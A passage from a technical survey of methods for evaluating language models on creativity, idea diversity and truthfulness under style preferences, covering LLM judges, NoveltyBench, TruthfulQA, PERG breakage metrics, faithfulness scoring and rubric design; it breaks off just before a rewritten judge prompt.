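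Part of the mismatch may come from the human ratings, because each story had only about two and an average of two ratings is unreliable.

Judges seem to do better on short, simple tasks. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites a tau of 0.49 between a judge and people for lists of unusual uses for everyday objects, higher than the 0.39 between people. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.49 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.70. For a complex task with several steps, the paper cites a Pearson correlation of 0.31. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) gives a Pearson correlation of only 0.16 between a judge and human reviewers, even when the instructions covered both novelty and acceptability.

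Formulas that score creativity without a judge aren't a good substitute for one. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how much of a text's phrasing is absent from a large collection of web text. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.07 with people's creativity ratings.

### Ten samples with one idea

None of these measures can detect when a model gives every user the same idea. Suppose ten users each ask for a creative image that explains the seasons. One gets a dancer who leans into a spotlight, another gets a skater who tilts towards the warm side of the rink, and the other eight get similar performers. Each image looks fresh to the user who receives it, but all ten show a performer leaning towards light or warmth.

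*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct ideas a model produces when given the same prompt ten times. A classifier groups two responses together if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other, and each group counts as one idea. For example, two stories with the same plot but different names belong to the same group.

A second score also takes quality into account:

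$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the response brings a new idea and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The constant $p$, set to 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another response after each one, so later responses count for less. These are the scores for three invented models:

| Model's ten responses | Quality of each | Distinct ideas | $U$ |
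|---|---|---|---|
| All performers who lean towards a light | 8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Four ideas, new at responses 1, 2, 5 and 9 | 8 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Ten different ideas | 6 | 10 | 6.0 |

A judge that reads one response at a time would rank the last model lowest, even though that model is the most useful to someone who wants several ideas to choose from.

Across NoveltyBench's 1,100 prompts, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, averaged 6.74, but its overall score $U$ was lower than GPT-4o's (2.81 against 3.27) because many of its responses were poor. These models are now old, and the counts are imprecise because the classifier matched human judgments on 79% of test pairs. If it wrongly separated two versions of the same idea a fifth of the time, it would count about two ideas, on average, in ten responses that share one, so small differences between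 low counts mean little.

The definition of a distinct idea also leaves out changes of tone and style. Counting ideas suits users who want new framings, examples or content, but it would miss much of what users want when they ask for fresh wording.

Researchers disagree about how much sameness in models' responses is remarkable. According to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the responses and found that they do not fall into just two clusters. They also object that the original paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would differ more anyway. After allowing for this, they still found some sameness, but they also found that prompting can reliably increase diversity. Human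 answers to the same prompt are a better comparison. NoveltyBench includes human answers to 100 prompts, and although its eight writers all came from one institution, their answers were more varied than those of most of the models.

### Cues that judges can mistake for creativity

The clearest controlled evidence concerns strangeness. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, paired short stories with copies whose words were in random order. They tested two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at several stages of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. These are the shares of 60 pairs in which the judge chose the intact story:

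| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, fully trained | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, raw model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, partly trained | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, fully trained | 40% | 98% |

The partly trained Zephyr model chose word salad 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated unusual text as creative, whether or not the text made sense. The fully trained models mostly picked whichever text came first. Larger judges may well pass this test, but it is easy enough to run on any judge before trusting its creativity scores.

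The judges also gave too little weight to the second half of the definition. Even when asked to pick the better story, they chose one that answered the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) similarly reports that models weight novelty more heavily than usefulness, while formal theories weight them equally.

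Length also affects which story a judge picks as more creative. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated this effect while holding the predictability of the text constant. If their logarithms are natural, their figures imply that doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points with the fully trained Zephyr judge and 7 with OLMo-2. When Fein and colleagues left out the step that balances long and short winners in the training data, the resulting reward model chose the longer story in most pairs.

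The evidence on ornament is weaker because it is correlational. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), experts' creativity ratings correlated with diversity and surprise, while those of non-experts and models correlated with measures of vocabulary complexity, such as the number of different words. Longer stories tend to contain more different words, so length could explain part of the correlation with vocabulary. Tutone and colleagues found that Llama's creativity score was most closely related to its score for elaboration, whereas people's was more closely related to novelty, surprise and value.

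The only evidence on metaphor is testimony. One expert in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues complained of sentences with the "superficial shape" of figurative language that didn't mean anything. This suggests that models easily produce empty metaphors, but not that judges reward them. A direct test would add stock metaphors to a plain answer and change nothing else. For example, an evaluator could call Earth's orbit "a cosmic dance" and pair that answer with the torch example in plain words. If the request was for a fresh example, a judge that picks the "cosmic dance" answer is rewarding ornament.

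### Experts or the user who asked

Creativity may have no single right score, so a judge that disagrees with people, as these low accuracies show, isn't necessarily wrong. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer evidence for this from five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the stories, such as sentence length and coherence. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, cared about the development of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts of emotion.

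Marco and colleagues argue that this explains why some studies find AI stories better than human ones and others find them worse. But lay readers and experts mostly rated different datasets, so some of the contrast between their ratings could come from differences in the stories.

Taste must be partly shared, though, because experts agree beyond chance on the Torrance questions and a reward model can predict 78% of Reddit users' preferences. Automatic judges do best where people agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the correlation between GPT-4o's overall ratings and people's falls from 0.43 for all responses to 0.28 for those people disagree about most.

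The user's own judgment should decide whether a model has followed their preference for creativity. If a user who loves puns and neat rhymes asks for a creative birthday poem, the model can give them what they wanted even if a panel of poets might find the result trite. Chakrabarty and colleagues follow the Consensual Assessment Technique, which treats the collective judgment of experts in a field as the most valid measure of creativity. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model writes fiction.

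| Aim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Find out how well a model writes literary fiction | Expert checklist |
| Predict what a particular audience will like | Pairwise choices by members of that audience |
| Offer one user many options, or many users different ones | Distinct ideas in repeated samples, with a check on quality |
| Find out whether a model met one user's request | That user's own choices, or a judge that knows what the user means by "creative" |

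The last of these needs many choices from the same person. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of preferences for personalising creative writing. Anyone who collects such data should show some pairs twice, because users also contradict themselves. If a user reverses 20% of their choices on the second showing, and the errors are random, each choice has about an 11% chance of being an error. Even a judge that modelled the user's taste perfectly would then match only about 89% of the recorded choices.

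## Scoring truthfulness and what a style request costs in accuracy

Readers can reasonably disagree about whether an image is fresh, but the correct answer to a factual question, such as when Earth is closest to the Sun (early January), doesn't depend on who asks. An evaluator can therefore measure how a style request affects accuracy by giving a model the same questions with and without the request and comparing the number of right answers. How to count right answers depends on whether the model picks from a list, writes a short answer or declines, or writes at length. For long answers, someone has to check each claim.

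### Multiple choice and TruthfulQA

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score because a program can mark it. The best-known test of this kind for truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which supplied the questions about common misconceptions in the *Amulet* test. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released its 817 questions in 2021, after trying out questions on GPT-3 and dropping many that it got right. In one version of the test the model picks from a list, and in another it writes its own answer. The written version also needs a score for how informative the answer is, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

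The lists of options contain strong clues to the correct answer, as two questions that Okite and colleagues reprint show. The first is what happens if you wear a tin foil hat. In six of the seven options the hat has some effect, such as blocking mind control, and in the other nothing in particular happens. The second question is whether evil spirits can possess people, and four of its five options begin with "Yes". A program could get both right just by picking the odd one out.

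The answers have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. Common misconceptions are a narrow kind of error, and a model that avoids them can still invent details such as the date of a treaty.

The option a model picks can also misrepresent what it wrote. Asked how many times a cat can die, one model chose "only once". With a user preference in the prompt, it switched to "A cat has nine lives", then explained that this is a popular saying, not a scientific fact. Okite and colleagues count the switch as an error, although the user would have read nothing false.

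### Short answers, with the option of declining

A model that writes a name or a number instead of picking a letter can also admit that it doesn't know. Plain accuracy treats that admission and a confident invention alike. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that the firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models, counts them separately. Besides accuracy, it gives a figure the firm calls the hallucination rate:

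$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}.$$

These are the results of three invented models on 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

A and B have the same accuracy, although A gives five times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate shows the difference, but it can also mislead, since C's rate is four times B's even though C gives fewer wrong answers. Publishing all three counts is safest.

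This matters for style requests because asking for brief or confident answers could lead a model to guess instead of admitting it doesn't know. Suppose a user tells model B to sound confident, and it guesses on the 40 questions it used to decline, getting 4 right. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 54%, so the request seems to have helped, but its wrong answers also rise from 10 to 46.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

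For long answers, the usual method is to have a language model split the text into separate factual statements and check each one against a reference text. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies this method to Romanian and gives the score as

$$F = \frac{|V(a)|}{|S(a)|},$$

where $S(a)$ is the set of statements in answer $a$ and $V(a)$ the set that the judge could verify. Evaluators call this score faithfulness. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. If an answer about the seasons makes four claims and the reference text supports three, it scores 0.75.

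Faithfulness to a reference is not the same as truth, because an answer that repeats an error in the reference is faithful, while one that adds a correct fact from elsewhere loses points. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses finer labels, classifying claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only supported claims count in an answer's favour, but the labels let an evaluator see whether it lost points for falsehoods or for something harmless. This is especially useful for creative answers, since a judge that splits a sentence comparing Earth to a dancer into separate claims may extract the unsupported claim that Earth dances.

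An answer can also lose points for honestly admitting a lack of information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS, a widely used tool that computes faithfulness, to 20 answers the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS scored every answer below full marks, including the five the author considered clean, because it counts advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It therefore agreed with the author on 15 answers, the same number as a rater who flagged everything. A judge built for the task agreed with the author on 19.

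The choice of judge also changes the level of the scores. In the same study, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge of the same answers raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 for one model and from 0.26 to 0.41 for another.

### Should a faithfulness score allow for length?

A request for detail gives a model more room for error, so length and faithfulness are hard to separate. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested this on systems that fetch documents and answer from them. They took 50 questions and had a model answer each one three times from the same documents. The instructions asked for one short sentence, for an answer based on the documents, or for a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 then scored all 150 answers for faithfulness:

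| Request | Average tokens | Raw score | Correlation between length and score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | -0.06 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | -0.06 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | -0.46 | 0.824 |

To adjust the scores for length, Levy and colleagues fitted one line to all 150 answers, predicting the score from the logarithm of the length. They subtracted the predicted part from each score and added back the overall average. This reversed the order, moving verbose answers from worst to best. They conclude that concise answers looked better only because they contain fewer claims to check.

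Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so that explanation doesn't fit. It would fit an all-or-nothing measure, under which one bad claim makes the whole answer fail. If every claim has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with two claims and an answer with twelve both score 0.9 on average. Verbose answers therefore scored lower because their added claims were less likely to be supported than the rest.

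By a rough calculation, only 61% of the additional claims in verbose answers were supported. Verbose answers were about 6.2 times as long as concise ones, and 64% of their claims were supported, compared with 82% for concise answers. The calculation assumes that the number of claims grows in proportion to length and that each verbose answer contains all the claims in the concise one, with the same 82% supported. On the same assumptions, a verbose answer contains about twelve times as many unsupported claims as a concise one.

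The adjustment also relies on a relationship between length and score, but within the concise and neutral groups, longer answers scored about the same as shorter ones. Length and score are related within the verbose group, perhaps because the documents had too little material for the longest answers, which continued without it. Much of the fitted slope, however, comes from the gap between the verbose group and the other two, which is the effect the study set out to measure. The adjustment therefore removes part of the drop in score caused by asking for detail.

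The raw score is the right one for users who want to know how much accuracy they lose by asking for detail, because the detailed answers they receive will also be longer. The adjusted score would make more sense for comparing two systems that got the same request when one writes more. Even then, it would be simpler to compare answers of similar length or to report the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer.

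Another result in the paper suggests that the wording of a request can matter more than the length of the answer it produces. On a larger collection of documents, a prompt that led to longer answers scored 0.774 and a one-sentence prompt scored 0.613. The higher-scoring prompt told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the documents were insufficient. Levy and colleagues attribute the gap partly to long answers containing more claims, which they think inflates the score, but they argue that more claims lower the score in the 50-question test. The instructions about evidence would better explain why the two results differ.

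### PERG's four measures

Okite and colleagues built PERG to measure how a user's preference affects accuracy. It has about 7,200 multiple-choice questions: 817 from TruthfulQA, 1,221 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and 5,170 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini proposed preferences that should change how an answer is presented but not its content. The researchers kept a few dozen, such as "I prefer answers that provide cultural context", and paired each question with one of them.

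Every model answers each question once without the preference and once with it. GPT-4o-mini compares the two answers and rates from 1 to 5 how well the one written with the preference follows it, ignoring correctness. A rating of 3 or higher counts as following the preference, even though a 3 means only a partial attempt.

Three of the four measures look only at $Q^*$, the questions that the model got right without a preference. Let $A$ be the share of these that it still gets right with the preference, $F$ the share on which it follows the preference, and $R$ the share on which it does both. Then

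$$\text{Breakage} = 1 - A, \qquad \text{Alignment failure} = 1 - F, \qquad \text{Robustness error} = 1 - R.$$

The fourth measure compares the full sets of right answers, $S_0$ without the preference and $S_1$ with it:

$$\text{Performance variation} = 1 - \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1|}{|S_0 \cup S_1|}.$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a preference. With a preference, it still answers 72 of those 80 correctly, along with 4 of the other 20. It follows the preference on 76 of the original 80, and on 69 of the 80 it both follows the preference and answers correctly.

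| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage | 8 of 80 became wrong | 10% |
| Alignment failure | 4 of 80 did not follow the preference | 5% |
| Robustness error | 11 of 80 failed in at least one way | 13.75% |
| Performance variation | 1 - 72/84 | 14.3% |
| Change in accuracy | 80 right before, 76 after | -4 points |

Breakage is much larger than the fall in accuracy because it counts the 8 answers that the model lost and ignores the 4 that it gained. The paper's results don't list gains, but they follow from two of the measures. As a share of $Q^*$, the gain is

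$$G = \frac{1 - \text{breakage}}{1 - \text{performance variation}} - 1.$$

In the example this gives 0.9/0.857 - 1, or 5%, which is 4 out of 80. The same formula gives the last two columns below, where the net change is the gain minus breakage:

| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error | Performance variation | Gain | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 3.8% | -1.2% |
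| Llama3-70B | 5.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 4.7% | -0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5% | 7.4% | 17.3% | 15.7% | 5.0% | -6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 16.7% | 14.5% | 27.5% | 30.5% | 19.9% | +3.2% |
| Janus-7B | 21.9% | 19.5% | 34.6% | 45.9% | 44.4% | +22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 12.4% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 12.7% | -13.6% |

GPT-4.1 answered only 3,000 of the questions, to save money. Adding a preference changed many answers, but for the two strongest models, the answers that became right made up for most of those that became wrong. DeepSeek-R1-70B and Janus-7B got more questions right with a preference than without one. Janus is a version of Mistral-7B trained on prompts full of user preferences, so it may do badly when a prompt contains none.

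Breakage overestimates how much a preference lowers accuracy, but it is still worth measuring, because a user who gets a wrong answer isn't helped when another user's answer happens to improve.

### How much of the breakage comes from style?

Any change to a prompt can tip a borderline answer, whether or not it has to do with style. Okite and colleagues ran a condition that helps separate the two effects. They replaced the style preference with five preferences that had nothing to do with the questions, such as a taste for vegan skincare and a dislike of team-building retreats. These are the breakage rates:

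| Model | One style preference | Five irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| Janus-7B | 21.9% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 20.6% |

For five of the six models, irrelevant preferences, such as those about skincare and retreats, broke about as many answers as a style preference, or more. Some of the CommonsenseQA figures behind the right-hand column look wrong. For Mixtral, they imply that the irrelevant preferences produced twice as many new right answers as the model originally had. But the pattern is the same on TruthfulQA and MMLU alone. Much of what PERG measures therefore seems to be sensitivity to extra text. The comparison isn't exact, because five preferences add more text than one. A future test could use a single irrelevant sentence as long as the style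 request.

The type of preference matters on TruthfulQA. Across models, requests for clear or concise answers made the fewest correct answers wrong, while requests for context, step-by-step explanation or creativity made more wrong. On the question about evil spirits, one model correctly answered that possession isn't real, but when the user wanted background information, it discussed religious traditions at length and answered "Yes". Okite and colleagues suspect that such preferences make models overthink. They found no consistent pattern on MMLU, which weakens their introduction's suggestion that a preference for brevity cuts necessary reasoning short.

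A request for creativity can change which answer a model gives. When asked where you have to carry books all day, a model first answered "university". For a user with a strong aversion to uncreative responses, it chose "large city" and imagined a book-loving superhero there. PERG's creative category has only two preferences, this one and one for emotional nuance, so it can't show how often this happens across the many things people mean by "creative".

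As one remedy, Okite and colleagues propose having a model answer without seeing the preference, then calling the same model again to rewrite the response to suit the user. This cut Llama3-70B's breakage from 5.6% to 1.1% and Gemma-2-9B's from 10.8% to 3.7%, but Mistral-7B's rose from 26.3% to 30.9%. Janus-7B's breakage fell to 5.2%, though mostly because it stopped adapting its answers and failed to follow the preference 87% of the time.

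Multiple-choice questions can't show whether the rewriting adds false statements around a correct answer letter. Okite and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics problems with written solutions, using Llama3-8B, and breakage fell from 23.8% to 9.4% and alignment failure from 46.6% to 7.6%.

### When brevity costs accuracy and when it helps

Other evidence on concision seems to conflict with PERG's. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish, with many questions based on satirical news. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. There was no such plan, so a model that named Italy and described a secret agreement failed. System prompts that asked for brief answers significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%, compared with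 prompts that gave no instruction about length.

Three models judged each response by majority vote, using a note that explained the satire. The researchers also labelled about 100 responses by hand for each part of the benchmark, choosing equal numbers from each language and from each of the judges' verdicts. This design shows how often each verdict is wrong, but it doesn't compare the judges' errors on short and ordinary answers, so it doesn't directly test the finding about brevity. A terse reply may reject a false story in a way that is easy to miss.

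In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Three small models and four larger ones then answered these problems again under a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. Hakim argues that large models make mistakes because their answers are too long.

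The two studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | Le Jeune and colleagues | Hakim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions based on false stories | Mathematics, science, common sense and reading |
| A good answer has to | Reject the premise | Give a known answer |
| Models | 17 leading models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Seven open models, from 2 to 405 billion parameters |
| Scoring | Three judges | Program that extracts the answer |
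| Effect of brevity | Worse in 11 models | Larger models much better, small ones slightly worse |

Rejecting a premise takes more words than giving a number, so a model told to be brief may leave the rejection out. This would also explain why preferences for concise answers did little harm on TruthfulQA in PERG, where the model only has to pick the true answer from a list. Hakim's results are consistent with this explanation. On BoolQ, where the model has to combine information from a passage, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

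The size of Hakim's effect also depends partly on how the problems were selected. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a harmless rewording makes it lose 40 of these and gain 40 of the others. Its overall accuracy stays at 80%, but the results show a gain of 20 points on the 200 questions it originally got wrong and breakage of 5% on the 800 it got right. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly, so almost any change to the prompt would tend to help them and hurt the small ones. PERG's breakage rate is biased in the opposite direction, because it covers only questions the model originally got right.

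Hakim tested only the word limit and a request for the bare answer. Testing a rewording that doesn't affect length would show how much of the 26-point gain comes from brevity. If brevity made no difference on the other 1,370 problems, the gain over the whole collection would be about 2 points. Hakim calls the estimate an upper bound because the chosen large models were especially prone to the problem.

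Both effects are probably real for some tasks, so an evaluator measuring how brevity affects accuracy needs questions with false premises as well as questions with plain answers. The effects may differ in size for current models. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and could check a premise during that step without lengthening the reply.

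### Errors that come from a user's history

A stated preference adds one sentence to the prompt, while an assistant with a memory may add pages of old conversations. If a user has often talked about scorching July holidays and asks when Earth is closest to the Sun, the model might wrongly answer "July" to fit the theme. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a personalisation-induced hallucination, and it counts as breakage in PERG's terms because the answer is right without the user's history and wrong with it.

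PFQABench has 500 questions about users' own past conversations and 500 factual ones. For each of 500 users, the factual questions were chosen from a trivia collection as the closest in topic to the user's history, so that the history would seem relevant but not help with the answer. Three models answered the questions with the history supplied in four ways, such as by retrieving old chats or summarising the user. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 9% to 40%.

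The prompts may partly explain this. They tell the model to answer from the chat history or the user summary, which don't contain the answer to a trivia question. The judge only checks whether the response contains the correct answer, so a model that follows this instruction and replies that the history doesn't mention it is marked wrong, just like a model that invents an answer. The main results also omit scores for the same models without any history, which would show how hard the questions are.

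Sun and colleagues also varied how much of the history they included in the prompt, and accuracy fell steadily as the share grew. This is better evidence that the history lowers accuracy, because the instruction stayed the same.

In another experiment, small models played students who learned facts from larger models. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history were about 10.5% less accurate. However, the ordinary teacher had instructions to explain in detail, step by step, while the personalised teacher had instructions to answer concisely from the history. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of history from the effect of brevity.

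The proposed remedy is a detector that reads the model's internal activity and removes the history's influence when it seems harmful. In its strictest form, it raised factual accuracy to between 58% and 86%. The detector was trained on the benchmark's training half, where the history is harmful on trivia questions and helpful on questions about the user. The two kinds of question are easy to tell apart by their wording, so the detector may do worse on a question that needs both a fact and a memory of the user.

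Style preferences that a model infers from history could also affect its accuracy on unrelated questions. To check for this, Spohn and colleagues tested the personalisation methods in their benchmark on TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Small changes in the TruthfulQA score mean little, though. If a method alters 80 of the 817 answers, and each is as likely to improve as to get worse, chance alone will typically move the score by about 1 point.

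Average accuracy can stay the same while some users get less accurate answers, so *TriAlign* (2026) also measures accuracy for the group of simulated users that fares worst. If personalisation raises accuracy from 80% to 84% for half of the users and lowers it from 80% to 76% for the other half, the average stays at 80%, but the second half gets a fifth more wrong answers.

A personalised answer can also leave out useful information without containing anything false. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the share of useful items an answer includes. This share fell in every model when the prompt contained a user profile or retrieved information about the user. A claim-by-claim truthfulness check would miss this loss because it examines only the claims the answer makes.

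## Choosing and instructing the judge

An evaluator who uses a judge has to choose a format for its verdicts, write its instructions and pick the model.

### Five formats for a verdict

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare five systems on 500 questions. The cost depends heavily on the format:

| Format | Judgments needed | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | 2,500 | Clear failures, such as an unfinished answer | No degrees |
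| Score from 1 to 10 | 2,500 | How strongly a response shows a trait | Scores bunch together |
| Pairwise verdict, every pair of systems in both orders | 10,000 | Small differences between systems | Doesn't show whether either answer is good |
| Rubric of ten criteria, one judgment each | 25,000 | Users who want several things at once | Criteria or weights may be wrong |
| Reward model | 2,500, with no text to generate | Very large tests | Its training may not cover the trait |

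People can easily verify a yes/no check, and several checks together can identify the kind of error, as PrefEval's four do. But a 40-word answer and a 90-word answer may both pass a yes/no check for concision, even if the user would much prefer the shorter one.

A score from 1 to 10 can record that difference, provided the judge uses the whole scale, which the judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues did not. A 7 for creativity may also represent a very different level of success from a 7 for concision.

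Pairwise comparisons can distinguish answers that would get the same score, but the number of judgments rises quickly with the number of systems. Comparing four systems with one baseline takes 4,000 judgments, instead of the 10,000 needed to compare all five with each other, but the win rates may be close to 100%.

A rubric shows where an answer fell short only if its criteria cover what the user wants. Soumik gave five judges a general rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judges' agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs changed by -1.0 to +2.2 points, and chance could explain all of these changes.

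A reward model is fast and always gives the same text the same score. But it gives no reasons for the score, and developers usually train it on what people like in general.

An evaluator can also combine the formats. For example, they could use yes/no checks for completeness, a 1-to-10 score for each trait, and pairwise comparisons only for systems whose scores are close.

### Rubrics written for one user

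Spohn and colleagues note that PREF, PrefDisco and ExPerT (a 2025 framework for evaluating long personalised texts) all split the verdict into separate criteria. In PREF, Fu and colleagues build the rubric in two steps, then score the answer. A model first lists what matters in any answer to the question, without considering the user. It then reorders the list for the user and adds anything missing. For the seasons question, the general list might be accuracy, the role of the tilt, completeness and clarity. For a user who wants concision, the model would add brevity near the top and move completeness down.

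GPT-4.1 mini listed about ten general criteria per question and added, on average, fewer than one for the user. A quarter of the criteria it added for users were things to avoid, which the general lists never included.

On multiple-choice questions from PrefEval, PREF gave the right answer the highest score 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The personal rubric may explain only part of this accuracy, because Llama 3 70B was just as accurate when Fu and colleagues scored answers against the general list alone. Only the user's preference makes one option better than the other three, so the judge presumably still had that preference in its prompt. Stating the preference may therefore account for most of a strong judge's accuracy, while smaller models gained more from the personal rubric. The test also used preferences about content, such as a dislike of fish, so it is weak evidence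 about creativity or length.

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, also give each criterion a weight. Their score for a response $r$ is

$$\text{PrefAlign}(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j),$$

where $v_j$ is what the user wants on trait $j$, $g_j$ is the judge's grade out of 5 and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Here are invented grades for two answers about the seasons:

| Trait the user wants | Weight | Sixteen words | 300 words |
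|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain words | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Includes an example | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted score | | 4.3 | 2.3 |

With equal weights the two answers would tie at 3.3. Li and colleagues treat correctness as a separate condition.

A model also decides which traits matter to each simulated user, which is difficult even for people. Li and colleagues had three annotators label ten relevant and ten irrelevant traits in each of 20 scenarios. The annotators agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.46), and the paper reports 61.5% accuracy against their majority label, compared with about 50% for guessing. If that figure describes the model's choices, many of these rubrics include traits that the user doesn't care about.

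Another source of criteria is the user's own writing. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, present a method called PARL that works as follows:

1. A model reads a sample of the user's texts and proposes yes/no criteria, each about a single feature, such as "opens with a question".
2. It checks every criterion against the sample and drops those that the texts don't consistently meet. At the strictest setting, one exception is enough.
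3. A new response's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write criteria that separate the user's real text from imitations by other personalisation systems. The reward depends on

$$\Gamma = \prod_{y'} \sigma\big(\kappa\,(S(y) - S(y'))\big),$$

where $S(y)$ is the score of the user's text, $S(y')$ that of an imitation, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\kappa$ a constant that controls how much a gap counts. During training, each criterion gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If the user's text scores 0.9, two imitations score 0.7 and 0.8, and $\kappa$ is 10, then $\Gamma$ is 0.88 × 0.73, or 0.64. A rubric that gave all three texts the same score would get 0.25.

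This approach suits an assistant that drafts emails in the user's voice. It is riskier for one that answers questions, because somebody who writes tersely may enjoy reading detailed explanations. In APM, Spohn and colleagues avoid assuming that people prefer to read text like their own by pairing writing styles with preferences at random. A rubric trained to recognise the user's own text could also reward typos and other habits that the user wouldn't want in an answer. The second step checks criteria against the same texts they were drawn from, so some criteria may reflect coincidences in a small sample.

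### Two prompts for the same job

The pairwise results in *Amulet* and *T-POP* both come from GPT-4o, with prompts adapted from AlpacaEval. The instructions differ in ways that matter for style:

| | *Amulet* | *T-POP* |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the verdict | Answering the question and matching the preference | Matching the trait |
| Unneeded detail | Counts against an answer | No instruction |
| General quality | No instruction | GPT-4o should ignore it |
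| Whose judgment GPT-4o should give | Most people's | No instruction |
| Ties | Allowed | Not allowed |

Zhang and colleagues ask the judge which response fits the preference better "without including unnecessary or irrelevant details". This wording repeats the request when the user wants a concise answer, but works against it when the user wants a verbose one, since a judge could call much of the extra detail unnecessary. The paper has no comparison without this wording, so we don't know how it affects the results.

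They also ask for the ranking "that the majority of humans would give". This suits AlpacaEval, which measures general appeal. It is also defensible for a simulated user with no known tastes, because the usual meaning of a word like "uplifting" is then the best guide, but it doesn't suit a real user whose tastes are known.

Qu and colleagues tell GPT-4o to judge the trait and "not general quality". This should reduce the advantage of answers that are merely well written, but it sets no minimum standard, so a sentence fragment could win on concision. The wording of the traits makes this problem worse. Each trait describes an answer that is creative, verbose, concise or uplifting "as much as possible", which, taken literally, makes the most extreme answer the best. GPT-4o must also pick a winner when two answers match the trait equally well, and its choice may depend on which comes first.

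### A rewritten prompt

Here is a version of *Amulet*'s prompt for a user who wants a verbose answer:

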